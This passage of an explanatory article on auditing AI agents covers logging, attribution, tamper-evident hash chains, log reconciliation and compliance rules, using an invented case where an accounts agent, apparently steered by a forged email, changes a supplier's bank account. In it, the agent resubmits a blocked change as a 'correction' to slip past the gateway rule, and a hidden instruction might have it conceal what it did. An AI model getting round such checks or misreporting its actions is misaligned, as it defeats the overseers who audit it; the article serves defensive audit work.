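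Cequence advises companies to judge a session by the activity in it. This catches password attacks but helps less with an agent working in an employee's session. Cequence (2026) describes blocking 3.51 million logins at one company, 3.09 million of them because the programs had not first established a normal browser session. That check wouldn't catch Marsh's agent, because it works in a normal session that she opened.

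### When the agent drafts and a person clicks

Many actions don't belong wholly to an agent or a person. Marsh's agent might fill in the form with Brandt's new account number and leave her to click "save". An entry naming only Marsh would hide where the number came from, while one naming only the agent would hide that she accepted it. The record needs separate fields for preparing, approving and submitting the change:

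| What happened | Prepared by | Approved by | Submitted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in the form; Marsh checks it and clicks "save" | Agent | Marsh | Marsh |
| Marsh dictates the new number; the agent enters and saves it | Marsh | Marsh | Agent |
| The agent proposes the change; Marsh replies "yes"; the agent saves it | Agent | Marsh | Agent |
| The agent finds the number and saves it without asking | Agent | Nobody | Agent |

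The full entry should also contain what Marsh saw when she approved the change, such as the old and new account numbers. If she corrected a digit, the entry should contain both the agent's version and hers. Otherwise an investigator couldn't tell which of them made a mistake.

Companies have to record whether an agent or a person took an action when it happens, because working it out later is unreliable. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), which deals with people who use a language model for part of an online study, suggests comparing the number of keystrokes with the length of the final text. A 300-character email with 12 keystrokes clearly wasn't typed out in full, but a person could have pasted it from a template or an old email.

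Web Bot Auth lets one party's signature cover another's, which preserves evidence that both contributed to a request. Meunier and Major specify that this doesn't express authorisation, delegation or consent. If Marsh's browser added a signature covering the agent's, an investigator still wouldn't know whether she had agreed to anything.

An agent that controls the browser may also be able to click the approval button. An extra login check doesn't always rule this out. The telecom carrier's visitors passed one, though the report doesn't explain how, and their users may have supplied the codes. Marsh should therefore confirm payments and changes of payee on a device the agent can't operate, such as a phone that displays the new account number. Without such evidence, the entry should list the submitter as unknown, in a session opened by `h.marsh`.

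## Recording what the agent did

A log entry that shows who prepared, approved and submitted a change has to combine facts from several programs, because no single program handles the whole task.

### Four places to make a record

A company can record an agent's work at the model service (the provider's servers, where the language model runs), in the agent's own program, at the tool gateway and in the target system. Each place handles a different part of the Brandt change:

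| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Marsh's request, the text of the forged email, the tool call that the model proposed | Whether the call ran, and anything the agent's program never sent to the model |
| Agent program | Every step it takes, including errors, retries and approvals | What happened inside the finance system |
| Tool gateway | The call's arguments, the policy decision and the reply | Why the agent made the call, and any call that took another route |
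| Target system | The old and new account numbers, and the login | Marsh's request, the email, and calls that never arrived |

The agent's program sends the model service the text of every email the model reads, so the service can keep a record of it. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes records made this way. When an employee uses one of Anthropic's agents on a laptop, Anthropic copies the session on its own servers as the requests arrive, so nobody has to install anything. But the transcripts contain only Claude's instructions and answers, "not what occurred on the device". If the agent runs a script that deletes 300 files and prints "done", the transcript will contain the command and the word "done". Companies can fill part of this gap for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by running their own security software inside the virtual machine that Cowork uses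 on a laptop. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* lists this as a beta feature.

The agent's program can make the fullest record, but it is also the easiest to tamper with because it may run on Marsh's own laptop.

A gateway can record each call before it runs and block calls that break a rule. Nian and colleagues report tests of one such gateway, Aegis, which some of them built. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about four seconds a day for an agent that makes 500 calls. False alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 harmless calls a day would get 1,200 false alarms.

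Only the target system can confirm that a change took effect. If the finance system saves a payment but its reply gets lost, the agent's program will record a timeout, and the agent may pay again.

To join the four records, the agent's program creates a session identifier when Marsh makes her request and attaches it to every model request and tool call. If all four records include the identifier, one search finds the whole run. A session can last all morning, so each user request also needs its own identifier, which Anthropic calls `prompt.id` in Cowork. Cowork also numbers the events in a session, but the numbering restarts when a session stops and later resumes. Sorting by number alone would mix the morning's events with the afternoon's, so Anthropic recommends sorting by time first.

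Some records share only a user identifier, which is a weaker link. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes one that connects Cowork's event stream with the records in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve transcripts. The investigator can use it to find Marsh's records, but if she ran six sessions that morning, the investigator still has to match events to transcripts by time.

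### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues offer a way to judge whether the joined records are good enough. They start from what an auditor must be able to state at the end: the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part of this verdict depends on a different dimension of auditability:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How Nian and colleagues measure it |
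|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, and total length of the missing ones |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who asked |
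| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A four-level scale of protection against tampering |

Recoverability has two measures because a log can include every action and still omit most of the details an auditor needs. Suppose the accounts agent takes four relevant actions (searching mail, looking up the invoice, changing the account and sending an email), and an auditor needs five fields for each. A log that lists all four actions but gives only the tool's name for each covers 100% of the actions and recovers 20% of the fields. A log that fully describes the account change but omits the other three actions covers 25% of the actions and recovers 100% of the fields for the one it includes.

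Lifecycle coverage matters because an action can look innocent without its history. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent worked normally or got around the policy.

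Coverage is also hard to measure. If the record contains no approval phase, either nobody approved the action or the software failed to record the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase might show which happened, though Nian and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. They measure the length of the gaps as well as their number, because a record that covers nine of ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

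A run counts as auditable if every measure reaches a threshold that the company sets. Nian and colleagues don't say how high the threshold should be. An average across all actions would be a poor choice. If the log covers 99% of 100,000 calls a day, the missing 1,000 could include every change to a bank account. It seems better to set a threshold for each kind of action, with 100% for payments and changes of payee.

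Nobody has yet shown that the framework works in practice. Nian and colleagues haven't measured all five dimensions on any single deployed system, and their evidence that today's agents fall short is indirect. They report 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, only 134 of them in the highest confidence tier. Most concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model, so they reveal little about the logs. The scanner's raw counts can also be far too high. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an automatic check classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

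### How one missing field can defeat a rule

To check the rule that a second employee must approve any change of bank details beforehand, an auditor needs the supplier, the time of the change, the person who requested it, the approver and the time of approval. Call this set of fields F, and let R be all the fields that the company recorded about the relevant steps, in any system. According to a result that Nian and colleagues prove, the record can settle whether the company followed the rule only if

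F ⊆ R

which means that every field in F is also in R. Suppose the finance system records an approval at 10:40 but not the approver's name. The auditor can't tell whether a colleague approved the change or Marsh approved her own request, so the rule is undecidable. The same is true of every other change of bank details that the system logged in this way.

Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result, since it follows almost directly from calling a field necessary. But it has practical consequences. If four of the company's ten rules for the accounts agent can't be checked without the approver's name, and the company doesn't record that name, it can check at most six of the ten.

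If the finance system doesn't record the approver's name, a separate ticketing system that does is enough, provided a shared identifier connects the ticket to the change. This is because R combines all the relevant steps.

The condition is stricter than some cases require. If the change went through at 10:42 and the only approval came at 11:15, the auditor doesn't need the approver's name to conclude that the company broke the rule. A missing name matters most when the company wants to prove that it complied.

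The company should therefore write down its rules and the fields needed to check them before it chooses a log format. This works for rules that software can check mechanically. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules for later research.

### A complete record of the Brandt change

Let's assume that Marsh's employer has a gateway in front of the finance system and joins the records from all four places. Its record of the change at 10:42 might look like this:

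| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Session and request | `s-5c19`, request 3 | Agent program |
| Gateway reference | `7f3a` | Gateway |
| Time of change | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Finance system |
| On behalf of | `h.marsh` | Access token |
| Instruction | "Get the overdue Brandt invoice settled" | Agent program |
| Agent and run | `accounts-agent`, run 611 | Access token and agent program |
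| Model | Exact version, in use since 1 September 2026 | Model service |
| Tool | `update_supplier` | Gateway |
| Arguments | Supplier 2093; account ending 9026; type "correction" | Gateway |
| Source of account number | Email 8812 in Marsh's mailbox | Agent program |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule SUP-4, version 3, which exempts corrections | Gateway |
| Approval | Not required; approved by nobody | Gateway |
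| Earlier attempts | One, at 10:41:58, as type "new account"; blocked because approval was missing | Gateway |
| Result | Saved; old account ending 4471, new account ending 9026 | Finance system |

The line about earlier attempts records that the agent first submitted the number as a new account and the gateway blocked it. Seconds later, the agent submitted the same number as a correction, and the gateway let it through. Without that line, the entry would look like a routine correction to an investigator.

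The company's policy has no exception for corrections, so whoever wrote SUP-4 made a mistake. The gateway applied the rule correctly, but an auditor who applied the real policy would find a violation. To discover the mistake, the auditor needs the rule's name and version as well as the word "allowed".

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for checking rules while an agent runs, requires a similar record for every action. An auditor should be able to determine which rules applied, where the software checked them, the outcome, and how the system responded. A log of refusals alone would not be enough, because an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the gateway had checked the successful change at all. In a simulated purchasing task, the design let through no violations of its strictest rules, assuming the software tested for exactly the right thing. When Besanson added errors to the checks,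 the remaining violations grew with the error rate. The exemption in SUP-4 is an error of this kind.

The source of the account number is probably the hardest field to fill in. The agent's program can list the emails the model received, but it can't prove which one the model took the number from. If only one of them contains the number, that email is almost certainly the source.

The record has no field for the model's reasoning. Anthropic leaves reasoning out of its transcripts, and a model's explanation of an action may not match what led to it. The instruction, the emails and the sequence of attempts are more reliable evidence.

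### What GitHub records

GitHub, which hosts software code, records some of these fields for its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the main ones, which would look like this in an entry (with the session ID shortened):

```
action=pull_request.create  actor_is_agent=true  user=octocat  agent_session_id=012345a6-...
```

Here `user` is the person who started the work, and `actor_is_agent` shows that an agent carried it out. The session ID appears only if the event came from an agent session.

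When GitHub Copilot's cloud agent saves a set of code changes (a commit), Copilot appears as the author and the employee as co-author. In March 2026 GitHub added a link from each of these commits to the logs of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. A reviewer who finds a strange line of code can follow the link to see what the agent was doing when it wrote that line, as long as the logs still exist.

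GitHub's audit log doesn't contain the prompts that employees send to Copilot from their own machines. GitHub tells companies to build a custom solution if they want to collect those prompts. In July 2026, it previewed a feature that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's SIEM from Copilot's cloud agents, command-line program and code-editor versions. The preview is open only to enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts or use GitHub's regional data storage, so other companies still have to build their own solution.

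GitHub also shortens any streamed record that would exceed 1 MB and marks it as truncated. Its list of fields for these records doesn't include `agent_session_id`, so companies may have to match prompts to audit log entries by user and time. Companies can also fetch the records on request, but only those from the last 48 hours.

The `actor_is_agent` field describes Copilot's activity. If a developer runs another company's agent under her own GitHub login, the log will presumably contain only her name.

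### How coverage of Claude Cowork changed

In late March 2026, Cowork was still a research preview, and Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity was "not captured" in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork "for regulated workloads".

MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026) misquoted this conditional advice as an unconditional instruction not to use Cowork for regulated workloads. It also described the logging gap as an architectural limitation, but the limitation turned out to be temporary. MintMCP sells a gateway that would fill part of the gap.

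Cowork became generally available on 9 April, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic later added Cowork and Claude Code to its Compliance API in beta for Enterprise customers, according to its undated announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Those customers could retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity with a verified user ID. The beta excluded Claude Code on the web and Claude Code sessions run through Anthropic's developer platform or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

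Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labels Cowork and Claude Code as beta, but similar exclusions remain. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the API still doesn't cover Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, use a developer's API key or go through another company's cloud. It also doesn't cover sessions on employees' machines if Anthropic has agreed to retain no data. Customers on the smaller Team plan can't retrieve any transcripts.

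A company also has to switch on the Compliance API before employees start work. Anthropic's *Visibility* warns that earlier activity can't be added to the record later. The ordinary audit log is no substitute because its exports omit the titles and content of chats, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

If the accounts agent had run in Cowork, a transcript would have helped with the Brandt case but might have been incomplete. Transcripts include the text of tool results, so the forged email should appear. By default, Anthropic cuts off each text entry at 10,000 bytes, which could remove an instruction hidden far down a long message, but the investigator can raise the limit to about 1 MB. Anthropic also replaces images and PDFs with a placeholder, and many invoices are PDFs.

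An investigator can also miss whole sessions. When a scheduled Cowork task runs in the cloud, Anthropic lists the agent as the session's owner and puts the employee who started it in a separate field. A search for cloud sessions by Marsh's user ID checks only the owner, so it would miss the tasks she scheduled. A message marked `not_captured` is also ambiguous, because Anthropic uses the same mark for content that its policies withhold.

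### OpenTelemetry and its limits

Cowork can also send events to a company's own systems through OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting data about running software. The agent's program gives each event a name, a time and a set of labelled values, then sends it to a collector, which forwards it to a SIEM or another store. Because many products accept the format, the company doesn't need a separate converter for each one.

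Cowork's events cover prompts, model responses, tool results, errors and permission decisions. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a permission event records whether the user approved an action, rejected it or had already given permission. That wouldn't show whether the rule on bank details was followed, because the rule requires approval from someone other than Marsh, who is the user.

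Anthropic states that OpenTelemetry doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. One likely reason is that current versions of Cowork send only metadata by default, which would show that the supplier-update tool ran and succeeded but not which account number it saved. A company can add prompts, responses and tool inputs through a setting on each device, but sessions that employees start on the web or a phone still send only metadata. For tool results, Anthropic's comparison of the two methods lists only details such as size and success for Cowork, so the text of the forged email would be missing even with that setting on.

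For sessions on a laptop, Cowork normally sends the events over the laptop's network connection, so events may go missing if the laptop can't reach the collector. The transcripts don't have this weakness, because Anthropic makes them on its servers.

Even a complete event stream might lack the fields an auditor needs. If the agent's maker left the approver's name out of an event, a common format lets the SIEM read the event but can't supply the name.

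OpenTelemetry is better suited to live monitoring because its events arrive while the session is running. If the gateway also sent its decisions to the SIEM, the security team could set an alert for a blocked call that soon succeeds in a slightly different form. That alert could have caught the change to Brandt's account within minutes instead of after nine days.

### How much to store

A company with 200 agents that each make 500 tool calls a day would have 100,000 calls a day to record. A short record of each call, with the names, times and decisions, might take 4 KB. Including the full text of prompts, emails and results might bring it to 200 KB.

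| What the company keeps | Each day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short records (4 KB per call) | 400 MB | 72 GB |
| Full content (200 KB per call) | 20 GB | 3.6 TB |

An ordinary disk can hold 3.6 TB, so the disk isn't the main expense. Searching the data in a SIEM can cost much more, since many suppliers charge by volume. The company can reduce that cost by sending only the short records to the SIEM and keeping the full text elsewhere under the same identifiers.

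The total can be much higher if the company stores the same text repeatedly. An agent's program usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 10 KB, the finished conversation is 200 KB, but saving every request takes 10 + 20 + … + 200 = 2,100 KB. It is better to save each new piece once and record the order.

### Privacy and leaked secrets

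The case for keeping full content is that short records can leave the most important questions unanswered. They would show that the accounts agent searched Marsh's mail and then changed a supplier's number, but not that the new number came from a forged message. Without the message, the company wouldn't know whether prompt injection caused the change.

But the same search of Marsh's mail might return a message about a medical bill or a complaint about a colleague. The people who wrote those emails may never have used the agent. The text can also include passwords and API keys. Anthropic warns that nothing masks credentials or personal data in its transcripts, so anyone who can read them may be able to use those credentials to log in to other systems.

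Metadata can be sensitive too. Cowork's events always include the paths of folders that a user connects, and a folder name like "Redundancies 2027" could reveal planned layoffs. The events also include error messages, which sometimes repeat part of the failed request.

Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting sensitive parts, and storing hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. They concede that they haven't established which of these methods leave enough evidence for an audit.

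Removing passwords and keys before they reach the log is the easiest choice, because an investigator hardly ever needs a working password. Account numbers are harder, since the investigator has to compare them. Hashing allows the comparison without displaying the number, but an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so someone who stole the log could hash every one and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, provided the company stores the key separately from the log.

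Another option is to keep full content only for calls that change something. This would save space but would discard the forged email, because the agent only read it. The choice should therefore apply to whole sessions. For example, the company could keep all content for 30 days, then delete it except for sessions in which an agent changed payment details or permissions. If those sessions account for 5% of the data, the store would level off at about 0.8 TB, compared with 3.6 TB for keeping everything for 180 days. The 0.8 TB includes 600 GB for the latest 30 days, 150 GB for older sessions kept in full and 57 GB for short records of the other older sessions.

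With 30-day retention, an ordinary session would still have been in the store when Brandt's bookkeeper rang on the ninth. Thirty days may be too short in other cases, since DTEX's research found that insider incidents took an average of 67 days to contain. A longer period would help investigators but would also leave more of the employees' correspondence in the store.

Analysts can do most of their daily work with the short records, so opening the full text of a session should require a stated reason and be logged. The company should also tell employees in advance what it keeps, because some may switch to personal tools if they find out later.

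## Making the record reliable enough for an audit

An auditor can rely on the record of the Brandt change only if nobody has altered it, nothing is missing, and the people being examined didn't control the only copy. Each of these conditions could fail at Marsh's employer. For example, the line about the blocked attempt at 10:41:58 embarrasses whoever wrote rule SUP-4, who could delete it if they also administer the log.

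### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column of this table adds what a dishonest administrator might still do:

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a change | Anyone with write access can edit or delete entries |
| 1: append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | Whoever runs the storage may be able to switch this off |
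| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before it | The administrator can recompute the chain or cut off its end |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can check who signed the entries | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false version |

The scale grades the mechanism but not who controls it. A signed log is weak evidence if the administrator under suspicion also holds the key. In that case, append-only storage run by another company may be better. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

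Protection also has to start when the software writes the entry. If the company signs September's log in October, the signature can expose later changes but can't show that nobody edited the log in September.

### A chain of four records

A hash, the short code mentioned earlier, changes completely if one character of the data changes. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the current record and on the previous hash:

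h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table applies this to the gateway's records of the Brandt case, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer). Suppose somebody later replaces the second record with a harmless supplier lookup:

| i | Original record r(i) | Original hash h(i) | Hash recomputed after the change to r(2) |
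|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice lookup: allowed | `a41c` | `a41c` |
| 2 | Update as "new account": blocked | `7be0` | `19d5` |
| 3 | Update as "correction": allowed | `c382` | `60fa` |
| 4 | Email to payments desk: allowed | `5d19` | `e277` |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets `19d5` for the second record, but the log still contains `7be0`, so something has changed. Replacing that one hash wouldn't hide the edit, because the third hash depends on it.

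A more careful forger would recompute every hash from the second record onwards. The hash function is public, so this takes a moment, and the new chain passes every internal check. Only somebody who knows the last hash used to be `5d19` can tell that `e277` is wrong.

Deleting records from the end is even easier. If the forger deletes records 3 and 4, the first two hashes still match. The log ends with the blocked attempt, as if the gateway had stopped the change and nothing more had happened.

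The remedy for both is to regularly send the latest hash to a place that the log's administrator can't alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, suggests storage that locks files against changes, or a public append-only log. Each hash protects only the records that precede it, so at 100,000 calls a day, hourly copies leave up to about 4,200 recent records unprotected, and copies every minute leave up to about 70. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so even frequent copies take up almost no space.

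An outside hash can show that a record was deleted but can't restore it. To recover deleted records, the company needs a second copy controlled by a different administrator. Storing the copy is affordable because the short records described earlier take up only 400 MB a day.

A chain also has to remain verifiable after the company deletes old data under its own rules. If the hashes depend directly on the text of emails and the company erases that text after 30 days, nobody can recompute the hashes. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by putting a digest of the content into the chain instead of the content itself, so the company can erase the content, keep the digest and still verify the chain. Digests of account numbers still need the secret key described earlier.

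### What protection costs

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for the Aegis gateway over 1,000 consecutive calls. One call in a hundred was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. They put a model's usual response time at 1 to 30 seconds, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

The gateway also signs and hash-chains its records, but signing isn't among the steps listed as part of the 8.3 milliseconds. The omission probably matters little. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that a different system takes 0.73 microseconds to add a record to a hash chain, less than a ten-thousandth of the gateway's delay. A signature takes longer, but normally well under a millisecond.

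The accuracy figures are less certain than the speed. The 1.2% rate of false alarms comes from only 500 harmless calls, so the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 2.6%. Those calls were also simple, such as database queries and file reads, so an agent with more varied work might cause more false alarms. The gateway stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but it could still miss about 6% of similar attacks, and real attackers can design new ones. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen it.

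### A sealed log can still be incomplete

Hashes and signatures protect the records that reach the log, but they can't reveal an action that was never logged, for example because the agent used an old API key to bypass the gateway. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly doesn't try to guarantee completeness.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain exposes false entries when the program writing the log falsifies them. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's record of its own activity and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

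Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Auditors may need to see rejected calls, as the blocked attempt in the Brandt case shows.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code. Two models from different vendors agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and disagreed on the other only over partial credit. A company could still add its own independent record.

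Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log written only by the party under examination cannot confirm that every action followed a rule. If an accounts agent makes three approved changes in September and a fourth, unapproved change that it leaves out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have written after making only the three approved changes. No analysis of the log can therefore reveal whether the fourth change happened. Signing the entries or depositing their hashes elsewhere doesn't help, because the fourth change has no entry.

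### Matching two logs

The remedy is to compare the log with one that the agent doesn't write. Suppose the gateway recorded 40 supplier changes that it allowed the accounts agent to make in September, while the finance system's own log contains 42 under that agent's name. The security team matches them by reference number:

| Where the change appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both logs | 39 |
| Gateway only | 1 |
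| Finance system only | 3 |

The totals differ by two, but four changes lack a match. If only one change had been missing from the gateway's log, both totals would have been 40, and comparing them would not have revealed a problem. The comparison therefore has to match individual entries in both directions. It should also compare their contents, since two entries can have the same reference number but different account numbers.

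The change that appears only at the gateway may be a call that failed before the finance system saved anything. The other three changes are more worrying because the agent may have reached the finance system by another route, the gateway may have lost its records, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao describes a similar hypothetical case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log shows only three. Because other people could use the account, the auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth email. A record of which program sent it would show whether the agent did.

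An action can still be missing from both logs. Someone who edits the finance system's database directly may leave no entry in either, and an administrator who controls both can delete matching entries. The company should put the logs under different administrators and remove any way into the finance system that bypasses its log.

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with a recorder outside the agent's program. The recorder logged the traffic between the program and the model, the processes the program started, and the files it changed. They altered the program's own records and checked them against the outside log. In the cleanest test, with the matching rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for added or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

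An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules set before the test also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after they had seen the records. A company will probably need to make similar adjustments before its own comparison produces few false alarms.

Reading the records carefully worked much less well. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the alterations in a set of 115 and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered copies. The most reliable of three language models detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

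The tests covered five coding agents on 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they don't show how well the method would work for an accounts agent that waits days for a supplier. They also assumed that the company running the outside recorder was honest. A model provider's stored copies can help check that assumption, and for 708 model calls they matched the outside log exactly. But those copies contain what the program sent to the model, so any false information it sent would appear in them too.

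### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Suppose an investigator asks the accounts agent why it changed Brandt's account, and it answers that it corrected a typing error. That may not be what led to the change. The explanation could even be part of the attack, if an instruction hidden in the forged email told the agent to conceal what it had done.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's tool calls and commands independently and compares them with the agent's own report. The comparison can expose an invented or hidden action, but the only evidence of the agent's intentions is still what it says about them. In the Brandt case, other records cast doubt on the explanation. The old account number ended in 4471 and the new one in 9026, which doesn't look like a typing error. The agent had also first submitted the new number as a new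 account.

Asking another model to assess the explanation can also be unreliable. Dai and colleagues had three models answer questions about agents' runs and state which parts of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. An agent's stated reason can still suggest where to look, but an audit report should present it as the agent's claim.

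### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for instance when an employee has copied it into a report and the original log is gone. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to recover who wrote what. Each agent has a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words. An auditor who has all the keys can use these biases to tell where one agent's text ends and another's begins, and which agent wrote each passage.

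The method using hidden signals assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in groups of four to six agents, across three arrangements. The best method without hidden signals got 73% to 77% right, so the improvement was useful but moderate.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, three methods of locating the fault identified the right agent in at most 4.2% of cases. Recovering authorship from the hidden signals raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%, but an investigator who relied on the result would still accuse the wrong agent about three times out of four.

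The method works only if every agent used its key when it wrote the text, so a company can't apply it afterwards to text written without one. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers didn't test attempts to forge or remove it. The method also identifies only which agent wrote a text. At Marsh's employer, it might show which agent wrote the email to the payments desk, but it couldn't show who changed the bank details.

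### Stating a claim that an auditor can test

Even with good records, an auditor can't test a claim as vague as "our agent's payments are approved". Zhao requires four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the accounts agent, the claim might look like this:

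| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Company payment policy, current version: a second employee approves every change of bank details beforehand |
| Actions and period | All changes of bank details by the accounts agent in September 2026 |
| Records and writers | Changes from the finance system; approvals from the ticketing system; allowed and blocked calls from the gateway |
| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support requires a complete list of changes and an approval for each |

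The claim has to name the policy because the Brandt change complied with gateway rule SUP-4 but broke the company's own policy. Otherwise the claim could be true or false depending on which of the two the reader had in mind.

One violation disproves the claim, but proving it requires evidence about every change. If the approval log for September is complete and contains no approval for Brandt, the auditor has disproved the claim. If the company lost part of that log, the approval may have been in the lost part, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true. Zhao would report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

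The approval should come from a system the agent doesn't control. If the agent's own chat window records that a colleague clicked "yes", the evidence of approval comes from the program being audited. The approval should also name the supplier and the new account number, or the agent could use permission for one change to make another.

Zhao adapts these requirements from ordinary assurance work, in which an auditor checks in advance that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The worked example is invented, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real company.

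### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep any logs it controls. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the Act as adopted in 2024, both must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

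These duties don't apply yet. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association, explains that the requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples from Annex III. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices, sorts mail or summarises meetings would not normally be on the list. If Marsh's employer used the same software to rank job applicants or decide which private customers could get credit, the logging duties would probably apply.

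Where it applies, Article 12 requires events to be recorded, but as Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim. Standards may fill in some of that detail. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

### What audit standards require

For an ordinary office agent, requirements are more likely to come from customers, contracts and the company's own auditors than from the AI Act. None of the following standards applies to the accounts agent automatically:

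| Standard | What it covers | When it reaches the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An independent accountant's report on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality | The agent is part of the service that the report covers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system for AI | The company adopts the standard and includes the agent |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents | The company or its supplier seeks certification |

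In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its controls and an accountant examines them. SOC 2 doesn't prescribe a log format for agents. If one control requires a second employee to approve changes to bank details, the accountant may ask for a sample of changes and the matching approvals. An agent that makes these changes without leaving that evidence can cause problems in the audit, even if none of the controls are specifically about AI.

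An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it doesn't prove that a particular agent's log is complete. AIUC-1 is more relevant because it was written for agents. But a supplier's certificate can't show how Marsh's employer connected the agent to its finance system or who can delete the log. A buyer should ask which agent version, tools and period the certificate covers.

Older security standards address part of the problem. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, one on dividing duties between people and one on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and other organisations can adopt it. Both controls are reasons not to let whoever wrote SUP-4 administer the gateway's log.

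### How long to keep the record

The 180-day store in the earlier example would fall just short of six months. A record from 14 September 2026 reaches six months on 14 March 2027, 181 days later. A company with a high-risk agent should count in calendar months or leave a margin.

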